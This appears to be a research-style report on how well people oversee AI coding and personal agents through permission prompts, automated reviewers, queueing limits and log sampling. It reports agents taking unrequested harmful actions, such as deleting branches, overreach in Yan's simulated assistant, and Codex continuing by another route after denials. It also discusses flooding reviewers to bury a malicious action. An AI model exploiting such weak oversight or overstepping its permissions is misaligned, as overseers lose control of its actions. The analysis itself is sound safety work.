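Visual-search experiments give some evidence that people miss some rare targets in easy tasks because they press a key out of habit. In a simple laboratory search, some people who missed a rare target had seen it but pressed "absent" too quickly. When they could correct their last answer, they caught these mistakes and the low-prevalence effect disappeared. The same option did not remove the effect when people searched realistic X-ray images of luggage, so habit doesn't explain most misses in hard tasks. Users of an AI agent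 may well recognise the feeling of having approved an action too soon, but a chance to correct the decision only helps if the action hasn't run yet or can be undone.

Mitchell and colleagues describe the psychology behind this with dual-process theory, which distinguishes fast, automatic thinking from slow, deliberate thinking. People mostly use fast thinking for routine decisions, and they don't easily switch to slow thinking in the middle of a task. The user whose agent deleted the branches might have seen the deletion prompt after nineteen others that afternoon that needed no thought.

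### Trust in automation and the loss of skill

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestion even when it is wrong. It can lead a person to do something harmful because the system recommended it, or to overlook a problem because the system raised no alarm. Mitchell and colleagues list it alongside the related tendencies of anchoring, in which people agree more readily with a system's decision if they see it before making their own, and complacency, in which they check less because the automation has usually worked.

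A permission prompt can lead users to approve a command they should have questioned. They read the agent's proposed command before thinking about what the right command would be, often next to a short description that the agent wrote. If the description says "remove stale branches", the user is likely to check whether the command does that, but may not check whether the branches are stale or whether anybody asked for their removal from the server. An alerting system can cause a different error, when a reviewer treats the absence of an alert as evidence that a run went well.

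Automation bias is hard to distinguish from reasonable trust. If an agent's commands are right 99 times in 100, relying on them is usually correct, and the effort of checking each one may outweigh the harm from the errors. Automation bias occurs when a person follows a wrong suggestion despite having the information to see that it was wrong, and would have judged the case correctly without it. To show that this has happened, an experimenter has to compare people who see the system's answer with people who judge the same case unaided.

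Lisanne Bainbridge described a problem that develops more slowly in "Ironies of Automation" (1983). Engineers automate the routine part of a job and leave the operator to step in when something goes wrong. The operator then gets less practice and knows less about what the system is doing. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise her argument, the more the system can do, the less prepared the operator is to intervene when it matters most.

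People who delegate work to an agent can lose track of the current situation within a single session. A user who returns after forty tool calls doesn't know which files the agent has changed or why it gave up on its first plan, so they can't judge the forty-first call. Their skills fade more slowly, over months. A programmer who has left git to an agent for a year may no longer be sure whether a given command affects the server or only their own machine, and someone who has used agents from the start may never have learned this.

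Mitchell and colleagues argue that both losses are already happening to users of AI agents. They cite studies that link sustained AI use to weaker critical thinking, and reports from developers who feel distant from the code they must review, but they describe much of this evidence as emerging or initial. The reasoning behind Bainbridge's argument is stronger than the evidence for it with AI agents. If the argument is correct, reviewers will get worse at judging the hard cases as agents get better at the easy ones. Testing this would require a study that follows the same reviewers over years.

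### What a high override rate proves

Hospitals and security operations centres handle large numbers of alerts every day. Prescribing software warns doctors about allergies and drug interactions, and bedside monitors sound an alarm when a patient's heart rate or oxygen level leaves a set range. In a security operations centre, analysts monitor an organisation's computer networks. *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* describes their work as tedious and monotonous, because they must investigate alerts one at a time and most are false positives.

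People in these jobs dismiss many alerts and are often right to, so the share they dismiss doesn't prove fatigue, though critics often cite it as proof. A doctor may dismiss a drug interaction warning because the patient has taken both drugs together for years without trouble. A bedside alarm may sound because a sensor has slipped off a finger. If 95% of alerts call for no action, a perfectly attentive person would dismiss 95% of them.

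Two hospital wards could both override 95% of their drug warnings, even if one heeded every justified warning and the other missed nearly all of them. Suppose each ward received 1,000 warnings, of which 50 were justified. Doctors on ward A might read every warning, act on the 50 justified ones and override the other 950. Doctors on ward B might read none and act on 50 chosen more or less at random. On average, two or three of those 50 would be justified, so the doctors would override 47 or 48 warnings that they should have heeded.

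A hospital could ask pharmacists to check a sample of the overrides against the patients' records and judge whether each was appropriate. This is a better measure because it counts the errors, but it still doesn't measure attention. On ward B, about 95% of the overrides would count as appropriate, since most of the warnings were unnecessary and the doctors were right to ignore them, though they didn't know it. A high share of appropriate overrides may only show that the software warns too often.

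Ward A overrides all of the unjustified warnings and none of the justified ones, while ward B overrides about 95% of each. In signal detection theory, ward B therefore has a sensitivity of zero. To show that people aren't examining alerts, one has to show that their responses hardly depend on the alerts' content.

Ordinary work rarely includes enough known harmful cases to make that comparison, so Evans and colleagues had to add their own. Their study is in effect a seeded test, and they suggest that hospitals could use the method routinely to check the quality of screening. The method can also rule out a lack of ability. If a reviewer misses a seeded case at work but catches it later when told to look carefully, they were able to recognize it, and the miss came from their attention, their expectations or their working conditions. If the log records response times, a very quick approval suggests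 inattention.

The same reasoning applies to Claude Code, whose users approve the great majority of permission prompts. Careful users would do the same if nearly all the actions were harmless. How often users refuse harmful actions would be a better measure of their oversight than the overall approval rate.

### What rest can cure

Rest works best against declining vigilance. Mackworth's participants recovered fully after half an hour away from the clock, and much shorter breaks helped in later experiments. Short shifts and regular breaks should therefore help people who watch agents live. If Dewis and colleagues are right about mind wandering, breaks may also help people catch some rare targets they would otherwise miss.

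A break probably helps less with habituation. A familiar warning may be more noticeable after a holiday, but it will become routine again if it keeps appearing in the same form and nothing follows from it.

Rest doesn't make reviewers more willing to report rare targets, because their reluctance comes from an accurate sense of how rare those targets are. They return to the same stream of mostly harmless actions with the same expectation. The radiologists in Evans and colleagues' study missed 30% of the cancers during ordinary working days, when they could take as long as they liked over each image. Automation bias doesn't depend on tiredness either, since a rested reviewer still sees the agent's answer before forming their own. Reviewers regain lost skill only through practice, and they lose more of it during time away from the work.

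## How well people judge an agent's permission requests

Two experiments from August 2026 measured how often people refuse permission requests they should refuse. In one, run for Anthropic, people refused about one in seven dangerous commands. In the other, by an independent researcher, people refused about three in five actions that went beyond their instructions.

### One dangerous command in a coding session

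Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

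The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Claude Code's automated reviewer, a model, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. With this many testers, the margin of error on the human figure is about two percentage points.

Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands, so their sensitivity can only be estimated. In ordinary use, people refuse about 3% of Claude Code's prompts. If the testers refused harmless commands at that rate, their sensitivity was about 0.8 and their criterion about 1.5. Evans and colleagues' radiologists had a sensitivity of 1.4 and a criterion of 0.16 in the clinic. By that estimate, the testers were worse than the radiologists at telling bad cases from good ones, and far more reluctant to object.

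The automated reviewer and the testers both stopped 137 commands. The reviewer blocked another 800 that a tester approved, for a total of 937, while testers refused only 6 that the reviewer allowed, for a total of 143.

| | Automated reviewer blocked | Automated reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

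Together, the person and the automated reviewer stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. That share was 0.6 percentage points higher than the automated reviewer achieved alone (89.0%) and 76 points higher than the person achieved alone.

Testers rarely caught dangerous commands that the automated reviewer, a model, had missed. They refused 15% of the commands that the model blocked, but only 5% (6 of 116) of those that it allowed. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the model's, they would have refused about 16 of the 116, so people apparently had trouble with the same commands as the model.

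The 0.6-point gain applies to a person who keeps answering every prompt the same way. Someone who saw only a few doubtful requests might examine them more closely. The other experiment gives some evidence on whether this happens.

### How much of the failure is fatigue

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated reviewer's refusal rate stayed flat. The testers' later rate was barely above the 3% of all prompts that ordinary users refuse. If the testers were like those users, their answers late in a session hardly depended on what the command would do.

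The decline during the session looks like approval fatigue, but testers were already missing about 83% of the dangerous commands early on. If all 1,053 had done as well as the early group, they would have refused about 179 commands instead of 143. By this rough estimate, the decline accounts for 36 of the 910 misses, or about 4%.

Fatigue in a looser sense might explain more. Testers who used coding agents at work could have arrived with a habit of approving requests, which a comparison within one session can't detect. Each tester saw one dangerous command, so the comparison also involves different people at each stage. Anthropic doesn't say whether the timing was random. If it wasn't, the testers who saw the command late may have been quicker to click from the start.

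People also miss problems while feeling attentive. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in some tasks, had a defect that passed the final checks in others, and had a defect that made the checks fail in the rest. Participants readily identified the faulty code when a check failed, but they often missed defects that passed the checks, and were often highly confident when they did. Some ran only generic checks, some never ran anything that would have exposed the defect, and some saw evidence of it but misread it.

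That experiment tested the review of finished code. A permission prompt offers even less help, because it appears before the command has had a chance to fail. Before the experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI, one of whom said they didn't look at much of an agent's work "unless it is not working". Someone with that habit would have no reason to check a request before approving it.

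Estimates of how quickly people tire of approving agents' actions are still largely guesswork. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who becomes less reliable under a heavier load, but its curve comes from a simulation, and it calls for a study to fit the curve to real reviewers. On Anthropic's figures, rest would at best bring a tired tester back from 5% to 17%. Showing people fewer prompts could help more, but only if they also spent longer on each one or stopped expecting it to be harmless.

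### Reasons to treat the 13.6% with caution

Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result. It published the study in the article announcing that automated review would become the default for most Claude Code subscribers. In its summary, Anthropic didn't list the dangerous commands or say who chose them. If Anthropic did, they may resemble the commands that its reviewer is designed to block, which would inflate the 89%. That resemblance wouldn't explain why so many people approved the commands, although the number of approvals depends on how obvious the danger was. The testers' expertise is also unclear, because Anthropic calls them "paid professional testers" in the text but "paid developers" in a chart caption.

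The testers in the study had nothing to lose and could reasonably assume that the test environment contained nothing worth protecting. They might have looked harder at a command that could erase their own work. But people often take more care than usual when they know someone is evaluating them, and it is hard to say which effect was larger.

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the study could not measure how much testers differed from one another. The 13.6% refusal rate could arise if about one tester in seven always refused dangerous commands and the others never did, or if every tester had about a one-in-seven chance of refusing. An organisation could improve its oversight by choosing better reviewers in the first case but not in the second. Planting several dangerous commands per tester would have distinguished the two cases, though testers might have become suspicious after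 the first command.

Anthropic still advises users to review the agent's high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. In March 2026, the company called automated review "arguably a regression" for people who carefully approve every action by hand. The experiment doesn't contradict this, because it measured how testers normally behave, not how well they can review when they try. But few of the 1,053 testers seem to have been reviewing that carefully.

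### What users do in their own projects

Usage data from Claude Code come from real work, but nobody knows which requests were harmful. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and in August that they accepted 97%. The acceptance rate may have risen because users became less careful, because the agent made fewer bad requests, or because the mix of users changed.

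The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they don't accept everything out of habit. A plan concerns what the user wants done, which the user knows better than anyone, and rejecting it can improve the result. Most rejected plans were probably unsuitable rather than dangerous, so the 39% doesn't measure how well people catch harm. It does suggest that users engage more readily with a decision about the whole task than with one about a single command. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), an interview study of developers, treats planning with the agent as a form of oversight, alongside limits set before prompting, live monitoring and later review.

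As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule by hand that lets some shell commands run without a permission prompt, and this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic also reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow interpreters such as Python, but it is unclear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those with rules. Anthropic considers allowing interpreters practically equivalent to allowing any shell command.

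Sixty-two percent of users have at some point bypassed permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed. The 97% approval rate counts only prompts that appeared, so it leaves out users who have turned prompts off entirely.

Some of these users may still be supervising the agent by interrupting it. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an Anthropic study of millions of interactions, in which experienced users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted the agent more often when something seemed unusual. Interrupting can stop a task that is going wrong, but it comes too late for a single destructive command.

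Anthropic also examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. In 6.3% of the manually approved sessions, the agent took a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that was at least as severe as deleting rows from a production database. The rate was 2.4% for sessions with automated review.

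Users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work, so the comparison can't show that manual approval led to more harm. It covers only flagged sessions, so the percentages don't measure how common such harm is overall. But if the model's grades are roughly right, people who have prompts switched on still fail to stop some serious actions that nobody asked for.

### A simulated day with a personal assistant

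Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied people outside the software industry, using everyday tasks. Yan preregistered the study, filing the planned outcomes and analyses before collecting data so that the results couldn't influence the choice of analysis. Yan recruited US residents through an online testing service and paid them $10 for about 11 minutes. After exclusions, 113 participants remained.

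All participants supervised an assistant through the same scripted day, in which it tidied their inbox and calendar, got them to the airport and finished their travel plans. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for these tasks and 7 were overreach. Everyone read the same plain descriptions of the actions, such as "Read your recent bank transactions", and no action affected a real account.

The three groups had different permission designs:

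- **Per-action approval** (34 people): participants allowed or denied all 18 actions.
- **Model-assisted review** (44 people): a model allowed 8 actions by itself and passed the other 10 to the participant, including all 7 overreach actions.
- **Standing rules** (35 people): before the day began, participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information. Five necessary actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

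The table shows how often participants approved each overreach action when a prompt asked them about it.

| Overreach action | Per-action approval | Model-assisted review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
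| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

Participants with per-action approval blocked 59.6% of the overreach actions, and those with model-assisted review blocked 53.9%. The second figure also measures people's judgment, because the model had referred every overreach action to them. With groups of this size, the difference could easily be due to chance.

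Model-assisted participants did no better, which is more surprising. Overreach made up 70% of their prompts, compared with 39% under per-action approval, so given the low-prevalence effect, they should have been more willing to refuse. Yan had also told them that the assistant would ask about actions it was unsure of. At least in this experiment, filtering out most of the harmless requests didn't help people judge the remaining ones.

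Yan counted an action as overreach if the tasks didn't require it, whether or not the participant welcomed it. Most people were apparently happy for the assistant to call the airport. Excluding that call, participants who were asked to approve each action blocked 68% of the overreach. Some of the remaining approvals may also have been sensible, since a traveller can decide when asked that $12 of insurance is a good idea.

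Standing rules gave the weakest protection. After adjusting for the action and its order, Yan found that the standing-rules group blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the per-action group, with a margin of error from 8 to 32 points. It blocked 14.5 points less than the model-assisted group, but that difference was no longer statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

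The rules participants set rarely decided whether an action could go ahead. Of the 140 rules, 114 were set to "ask", 16 to "never" and 10 to "allow". Most of the overreach therefore reached participants as prompts, and they approved two-thirds of those. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133, and the other 15 ran under an "allow" rule.

Selection may explain part of the high approval rate. The most cautious participants could choose "never", which stopped the prompts, so those who still saw prompts were probably more willing to approve. But the group also let more overreach through in total, even with the automatic blocks counted in its favour. People who had set rules may have felt they had already dealt with the risk, although the experiment can't confirm this.

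Some participants approved actions that they had ruled out minutes earlier. Before the simulated day, everyone had said whether an assistant should do such things automatically, ask first or never do them. In the standing-rules group, 56 overreach prompts concerned an action that the participant had marked "never". Participants approved 24 of these prompts, and 17 of the 35 participants did so at least once. They may have changed their minds for good reasons once they saw the details, but their earlier answers didn't prevent the approvals.

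Setting private information to "never" would have blocked two overreach actions and nothing that the tasks required, but 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". They couldn't have known in advance that "never" would block nothing they needed. In the other three categories, "never" would have stopped something useful, and the "never" rules that participants set blocked 11 necessary actions. Participants in all three groups reported a high sense of control, even though the amount of overreach that went ahead differed considerably between the groups.

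Yan assigned people to the groups at random, then recruited 19 more for the standing-rules group alone because it was smaller than the others. More than half of that group's 35 members therefore weren't randomly assigned. The pattern also holds in the original sample of 94 people, where standing rules blocked 25 points less overreach than per-action approval. That estimate is based on only 16 people with standing rules, and the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 40 points.

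### Why refusal rates of 14% and 60% can both be right

The two experiments tested different kinds of judgment under different conditions.

| | Anthropic | Yan, per-action approval |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,053 paid testers on a coding task | 34 people outside the software industry |
| Requests to refuse | 1 in a session | 7 of 18 |
| What the prompt showed | A command | A plain-language description |
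| Length | 50 or more prompts for some testers | 18 prompts |
| Severity | Clearly dangerous | Mostly a small cost or a loss of privacy |
| Share refused | 13.6% | 59.6% |

The rarity of requests that should be refused probably explains part of the gap. More than a third of the prompts Yan's participants saw contained something to refuse, so they soon learned that refusing was a normal part of the job. A coding tester might have approved dozens of harmless commands before seeing the dangerous one. But rarity is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because refusals didn't rise in Yan's model-assisted group, where overreach was even more common.

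The language a request is written in may matter as much. Anyone can understand a request to post their travel plans publicly, but even an expert can't always judge a shell command from its text. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) gives the example of a routine command for cleaning up and rebuilding a program.

Session length can explain only a little of the difference between the two groups. Yan's participants stopped after 18 decisions, while Anthropic's testers did worst after 50 prompts, but even early in a session the testers refused only 17%.

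The difference in severity makes the gap harder to explain, since people should object more often to a dangerous command than to a $12 insurance policy. But the insurance may be easier to refuse, because people need no expertise to decide they don't want it, and the trip can go ahead without it. Someone who refuses to let a coding agent run a command may fear holding up the task.

Yan's participants and Anthropic's testers also had different tasks. Yan told participants to make decisions as the assistant acted, "like supervising a new assistant". They spent an average of 142 seconds on the 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each. Anthropic's testers had come for a coding study, and the prompts interrupted their work.

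Yan's per-action participants also refused about 6% of the necessary actions. This gives them a sensitivity of about 1.8 and a criterion of about 0.7, compared with rough estimates of 0.8 and 1.5 for Anthropic's testers. Yan's participants were readier to refuse, but they were also better at telling the two kinds of action apart.

Neither experiment varied these conditions one at a time, so the size of each effect is unknown. Anthropic's experiment more closely resembles a programmer's afternoon with a coding agent, while Yan's is a better guide to someone's first day with a personal assistant. If the assistant rarely does anything unwelcome over several months, that person's refusal rate might well fall towards the lower figure.

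### What practitioners say about their decisions

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked software practitioners how they handle permission requests in their own work, which neither experiment did. They interviewed 18 practitioners between June and August 2026 and used the answers to design a survey. They recruited the 115 respondents through industry contacts, social media and online communities, and put the questions about permissions to the 107 who had noticed such requests or weren't sure whether they had.

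Nearly half of respondents (47.7%) said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. Some looked only at part of a request, such as the named file (31.8%) or the command or title (25.2%). Respondents could select several answers, so these groups overlap. A third (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time.

The interviews suggest several reasons, only some of which amount to tiredness. One interviewee found reading and approving each request exhausting, and another said that having to click every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster. A third stopped caring because the agent kept asking for similar permissions. Delivery pressure can remove review altogether. One interviewee said that with three hours left, he would read nothing, test the result and ship it if it worked.

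In the survey, 76.6% of practitioners said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully than other requests, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. More than half (56.1%) said they would never grant an agent administrator access, and 61.7% would never grant access to sensitive data. If people followed these rules consistently, they would catch many dangerous commands even if they skimmed other requests.

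Anthropic's testers gave little sign of following such rules. They may have cared less because the project wasn't theirs, or they may not have recognised that the command deserved attention. A rule to check deletions carefully helps only if the user notices that a command deletes something.

Salerno and colleagues relied on self-reports and did not observe people's decisions. In the survey, 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions, but people who answer a survey about permissions probably care about them more than most, and few people like to admit carelessness. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how well practitioners review requests. The study is more useful for showing why someone might approve a request they don't agree with. The researchers warn that tools shouldn't treat repeated approval as a lasting preference.

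A refusal can be just as hard to interpret. One interviewee repeatedly denied requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, while debugging a program. He meant to rule out a whole approach, but each permission prompt let him reject only one action. Codex stopped asking and continued the task another way, and he couldn't tell whether it was still staying within the limits he had tried to set.

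## How many actions people can check

Even a reviewer who judged every request correctly could check only a limited number in an hour. Agents work quickly and many can run at once, so whether reviewers can keep up depends on how many actions reach them and how long each one takes to read.

### Reviewer hours

Let $N$ be the number of agents, $a$ the number of calls each makes per hour, $e$ the share of calls that go to a person, and $t$ the minutes that one review takes. The number of reviewers this keeps busy is

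$$L = \frac{N \, a \, e \, t}{60}$$

Suppose a company runs 50 agents that each make 20 calls an hour, and reviewing a call takes one minute. If people check all 1,000 calls each hour, $L$ is 16.7, so 17 people would have to review almost without a pause. Yan's participants spent about eight seconds on each plain-language request. At that pace, $L$ falls to 2.2, but few people could work out in eight seconds what a shell command will delete.

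The company can reduce the load most by lowering $e$. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports a snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, and the other 720 would have needed a person's approval. An automated reviewer reviewed those 720 instead and left three to the user. The researchers call the snapshot illustrative, because the ratios depend on the task and the settings.

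Another possible cut-off is whether an action can be reversed. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that 0.8% of a sample of 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents appeared to be irreversible. The figure is rough because a model made that judgment with limited knowledge of the customers' systems.

| Calls that go to a person | Share | Reviews per hour | Reviewers kept busy |
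|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 1,000 | 16.7 |
| Those that leave the sandbox | 7.2% | 72 | 1.2 |
| Those that appear irreversible | 0.8% | 8 | 0.13 |
| Those an automated reviewer leaves to the user | 0.03% | 0.3 | 0.005 |

A more accurate agent doesn't necessarily need less review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, the first system needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the second 29.6%. The first system's errors may have been harder to predict, which would have required people to check more of its correct work to find them.

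Reviewing calls in batches makes interruptions less frequent but longer. The same paper cites a study of 86 deployed systems, 68% of which run for at most ten steps before a person intervenes. If a step is one call, stopping after every ten would mean 100 reviews an hour for the 50 agents. Each review might take five minutes, which would keep more than eight reviewers busy.

### Waiting time near full use

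Requests arrive at irregular intervals, so a queue forms well before reviewers are fully occupied. *SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for governing agents, applies a standard formula from queueing theory. Let $\lambda = N a e$ be the number of requests per hour, $\mu = 60/t$ the number of reviews one person can complete per hour, and $R$ the number of reviewers. Utilisation, the share of their time that reviewers are busy, is $\rho = \lambda / (R\mu)$. The average wait before a review begins, in hours, is

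$$W = \frac{P_{\text{wait}}}{R\mu - \lambda}$$

where $P_{\text{wait}}$ is the probability that every reviewer is busy when a request arrives. With a single reviewer, $P_{\text{wait}}$ equals $\rho$, and the wait in minutes is $t\rho/(1-\rho)$. For the 50 agents and one-minute reviews, one reviewer would produce these waits:

| Share of calls sent to the reviewer | Requests per hour | Utilisation | Average wait |
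|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0% | 30 | 50% | 1 minute |
| 4.8% | 48 | 80% | 4 minutes |
| 5.4% | 54 | 90% | 9 minutes |
| 5.7% | 57 | 95% | 19 minutes |
| 5.9% | 59 | 98% | 59 minutes |
| 6.0% | 60 | 100% | Grows without limit |

Going from 5.4% to 5.7% adds only three requests an hour but lengthens the average wait by ten minutes. At OpenAI's 7.2%, one reviewer would fall behind by 12 requests an hour and have 96 waiting at the end of an eight-hour day.

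Two reviewers could comfortably handle the 7.2%, with an average wait of 34 seconds. But if they spent 90 seconds on each request instead of 60, their utilisation would rise from 60% to 90% and the average wait would grow elevenfold, to 6.4 minutes. Reviewers who can see the queue therefore have a strong reason to skim, and a manager who tracks only waiting times would think their work had improved.

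The formula assumes that requests arrive independently and at a steady average rate. Agents often send requests in bursts, which lengthens the waits. But an agent that stops until someone answers sends no further requests, so the queue for 50 such agents could never exceed 50, though a shortage of reviewers would leave agents idle.

*SARC* requires the system to refuse a request that no reviewer can answer in time. In its example, software holds any purchase order of €50,000 or more for ten minutes, then refuses it if no reviewer has answered. If the two reviewers took two minutes over each request, they could answer only 60 of the 72 that arrived each hour, so at least one in six would expire unread. Refusing expired requests is safe, but users may lose patience. Approving them automatically would let work continue, but requests would go through unreviewed whenever the reviewers were overloaded.

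Software can also send people fewer requests when they are busy. Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, model a team of experts who check an automated system's riskiest cases, where every case that joins the queue delays those behind it. They prove that the optimal policy in their model passes on fewer cases as the backlog grows, and more when the automated system becomes less reliable. Under such a policy, an action that a person would check at a quiet time might run unreviewed when reviewers are busy.

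The two rules conflict when a faulty update makes the automated system less reliable, because the need for review rises just as the queue fills up. Wang and Rachev show that beyond a certain combination of volume and unreliability, no policy can maintain safety standards without an ever-growing queue. Their model accounts for labour and delay but not for reviewers' mistakes, so it probably overestimates how well an overloaded team would perform.

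### Precision when harm is rare

Many of the requests that reach a person are false alarms. Let $b$ be the base rate, $m$ the miss rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate of the software that flags actions. Out of $n$ actions, $nb$ are harmful, and the software flags $nb(1-m)$ of them. It also flags $n(1-b)f$ of the harmless ones. Precision is the harmful share of everything it flags:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{b(1-m)}{b(1-m) + (1-b)f}$$

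Suppose one action in 10,000 is harmful. Anthropic reported a false-alarm rate of 0.4% and a miss rate of 17% for Claude Code's automated reviewer. At those rates, the reviewer would raise about 40 false alarms per 10,000 actions and have an 83% chance of flagging the harmful one, so about 2% of its flags would be correct (0.83 / 40.8). The reviewer's fast first stage has a false-alarm rate of 8.5% and a miss rate of 6.6%. Used alone, it would raise about 850 false alarms, and about 0.1% of its flags would be correct.

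The 50 agents would take ten hours to make 10,000 calls. The full reviewer would produce four alerts an hour, so one person could spend ten minutes on each. The first stage alone would produce 85 an hour and need 14 people at that pace. Even with the full reviewer, a person would read about 49 alerts for each harmful action. People in visual search experiments miss many targets when targets are about that rare.

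The base rate of one in 10,000 is an assumption, as nobody has published a reliable figure for ordinary work. Precision depends heavily on the base rate. With the full reviewer's error rates, precision would vary as follows.

| Harmful actions per 10,000 | Harmful actions flagged | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | 40 | 2% |
| 10 | 8.3 | 40 | 17% |
| 100 | 83 | 40 | 68% |

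When harm is rare, catching more of it barely improves precision. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, catching every harmful action would raise precision only from 2.0% to 2.4%. For half of the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 0.4% to about one in 12,000 harmless actions, almost fifty times lower.

### A model of a tiring reviewer

The arithmetic so far treats a person's hundredth review as equal to the first. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, published in June 2026, the independent researcher Emre Turan assumes that people get worse as they go. Let $\ell$ be the number of reviews a person has done and $C$ their capacity, the number they can do before tiring. Their reliability, the chance that they catch a harmful action, is

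$$r(\ell) = \max\bigl(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02\,\max(0,\, \ell - C)\bigr)$$

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches every harmful action up to the 25th review. Each further review lowers the chance of catching one by two percentage points, to 80% at the 35th review and 60% at the 45th. From the 65th review onwards, the chance stays at 20%.

Turan tested this reviewer on 125 actions that a coding agent might take, deliberately including many hard cases. He labelled 42 of them safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block. The simulation works as follows:

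1. Software gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100.
2. Actions that score below a threshold run without review, and the rest go to the person.
3. An action that isn't labelled safe gets through if its score is below the threshold, or if the person misses it, which happens with probability $1 - r(\ell)$.
4. Turan repeats this for different thresholds to find the one that lets the least harm through.

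| Capacity $C$ | Best share to send to the person | Harmful actions let through at that share | Harmful actions let through if the person reviews everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At every capacity, having the person review every action lets more harm through than having them review only some. With a capacity of 25, the best threshold sends the person 80 of the 125 actions. The software then wrongly allows some harmful actions, but the person is less tired when judging the 80. When Turan left fatigue out and counted allowing an action that should be blocked as 50 times worse than a false alarm, the best policy was to send the person almost every action.

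This result follows from the assumed curve, as Turan acknowledges, and is not a finding about real people. The test also relies on 125 actions labelled by one author. Turan checked whether other reviewers would agree about the risks by using three language-model personas instead of human raters. The "pragmatic" persona rated 87 of the actions safe, while the "cautious" one rated 45 safe. Two-thirds of the actions count as harmful, a far higher share than in ordinary work, and the simulated reviewer never takes a break.

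The model's least realistic assumption is that a fresh reviewer is perfect. In Anthropic's experiment, testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If the catch rate fell in a straight line from 17% at the first review to 5% at the fiftieth and then stayed there, a person who reviewed all 125 actions would catch about 7% of the harmful ones. If the software passed on only 80 actions, all of them harmful, the person would still catch only about 8% of the total.

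Sending fewer requests helps more when harm is rare. If one of the 125 actions were harmful and the software sent the person ten, including that one, the person's chance of catching it would more than double, from about 7% to 16%. They would still miss it about five times out of six.

Capacity is hard to estimate from existing data. Anthropic says developers face "dozens or hundreds" of important security decisions a day from permission prompts, so many of them would exceed even a capacity of 50. But this figure doesn't show when developers begin to tire, or whether a lunch break restores them.

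*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed people who review code submitted by coding agents. Approval rates rose over time by 9.1 percentage points among 241 reviewers of code from Copilot and by 3.8 points among 95 reviewers of code from Devin. Based on how much effort reviewers put into their comments, the researchers think habituation is a more likely explanation than reviewers learning to trust good code. Among reviewers whose approval rate changed by at least five points, 65% approved more and 35% approved less. A single curve that declines for everyone, like Turan's, would be a poor fit for those who approved less.

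Someone can also create excess volume on purpose, to bury a malicious action among harmless requests that wear the reviewer out.

### Reading a sample of the log

Reading logs afterwards doesn't hold up the agents, and an organisation can choose how many to read. Suppose it picks a share $s$ of its sessions at random and a reader goes through each one in full. The chance of not picking a particular bad session is $1 - s$. If there are $k$ independent bad sessions, the chance of missing all of them is

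$$(1-s)^k$$

Readers also overlook problems. The organisation finds a bad session only if it picks that session, with probability $s$, and the reader recognises the problem, with probability $q$. The chance of missing all $k$ bad sessions becomes $(1-sq)^k$.

| Bad sessions $k$ | All missed, 1% sample, perfect reader | All missed, 5% sample, perfect reader | All missed, 5% sample, reader recognises half |
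|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 95% | 97.5% |
| 10 | 90% | 60% | 78% |
| 50 | 61% | 8% | 28% |
| 100 | 37% | 0.6% | 8% |

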